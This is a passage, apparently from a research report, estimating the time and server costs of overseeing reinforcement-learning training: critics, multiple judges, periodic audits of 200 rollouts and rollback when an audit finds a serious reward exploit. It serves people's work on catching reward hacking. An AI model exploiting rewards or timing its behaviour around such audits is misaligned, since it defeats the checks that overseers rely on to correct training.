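These are estimates for one set-up, and the critic's figure is the least certain. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and used only half of each batch to train solutions. Together, these changes could mean eight times as many steps. They don't give the actual ratio, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to write the critiques.

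Early stopping can use the audit labels, so it adds no further time. Verifiable rewards can save time, because scoring every second step with a rule instead of the judge would halve the judging and shorten the run by almost three hours. The log-reading agent cost about $0.05 per run in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Developers can avoid some of the delays by using more servers or risking wasted training. Adding two servers, for a total of four, would let all three judges work at once without lengthening the run. Training could also continue during an audit. With four auditors, an audit of 200 rollouts takes 50 minutes, during which the policy would complete about 26 more steps. If the audit found a serious exploit, the developer would have to discard those steps and return to an earlier checkpoint.
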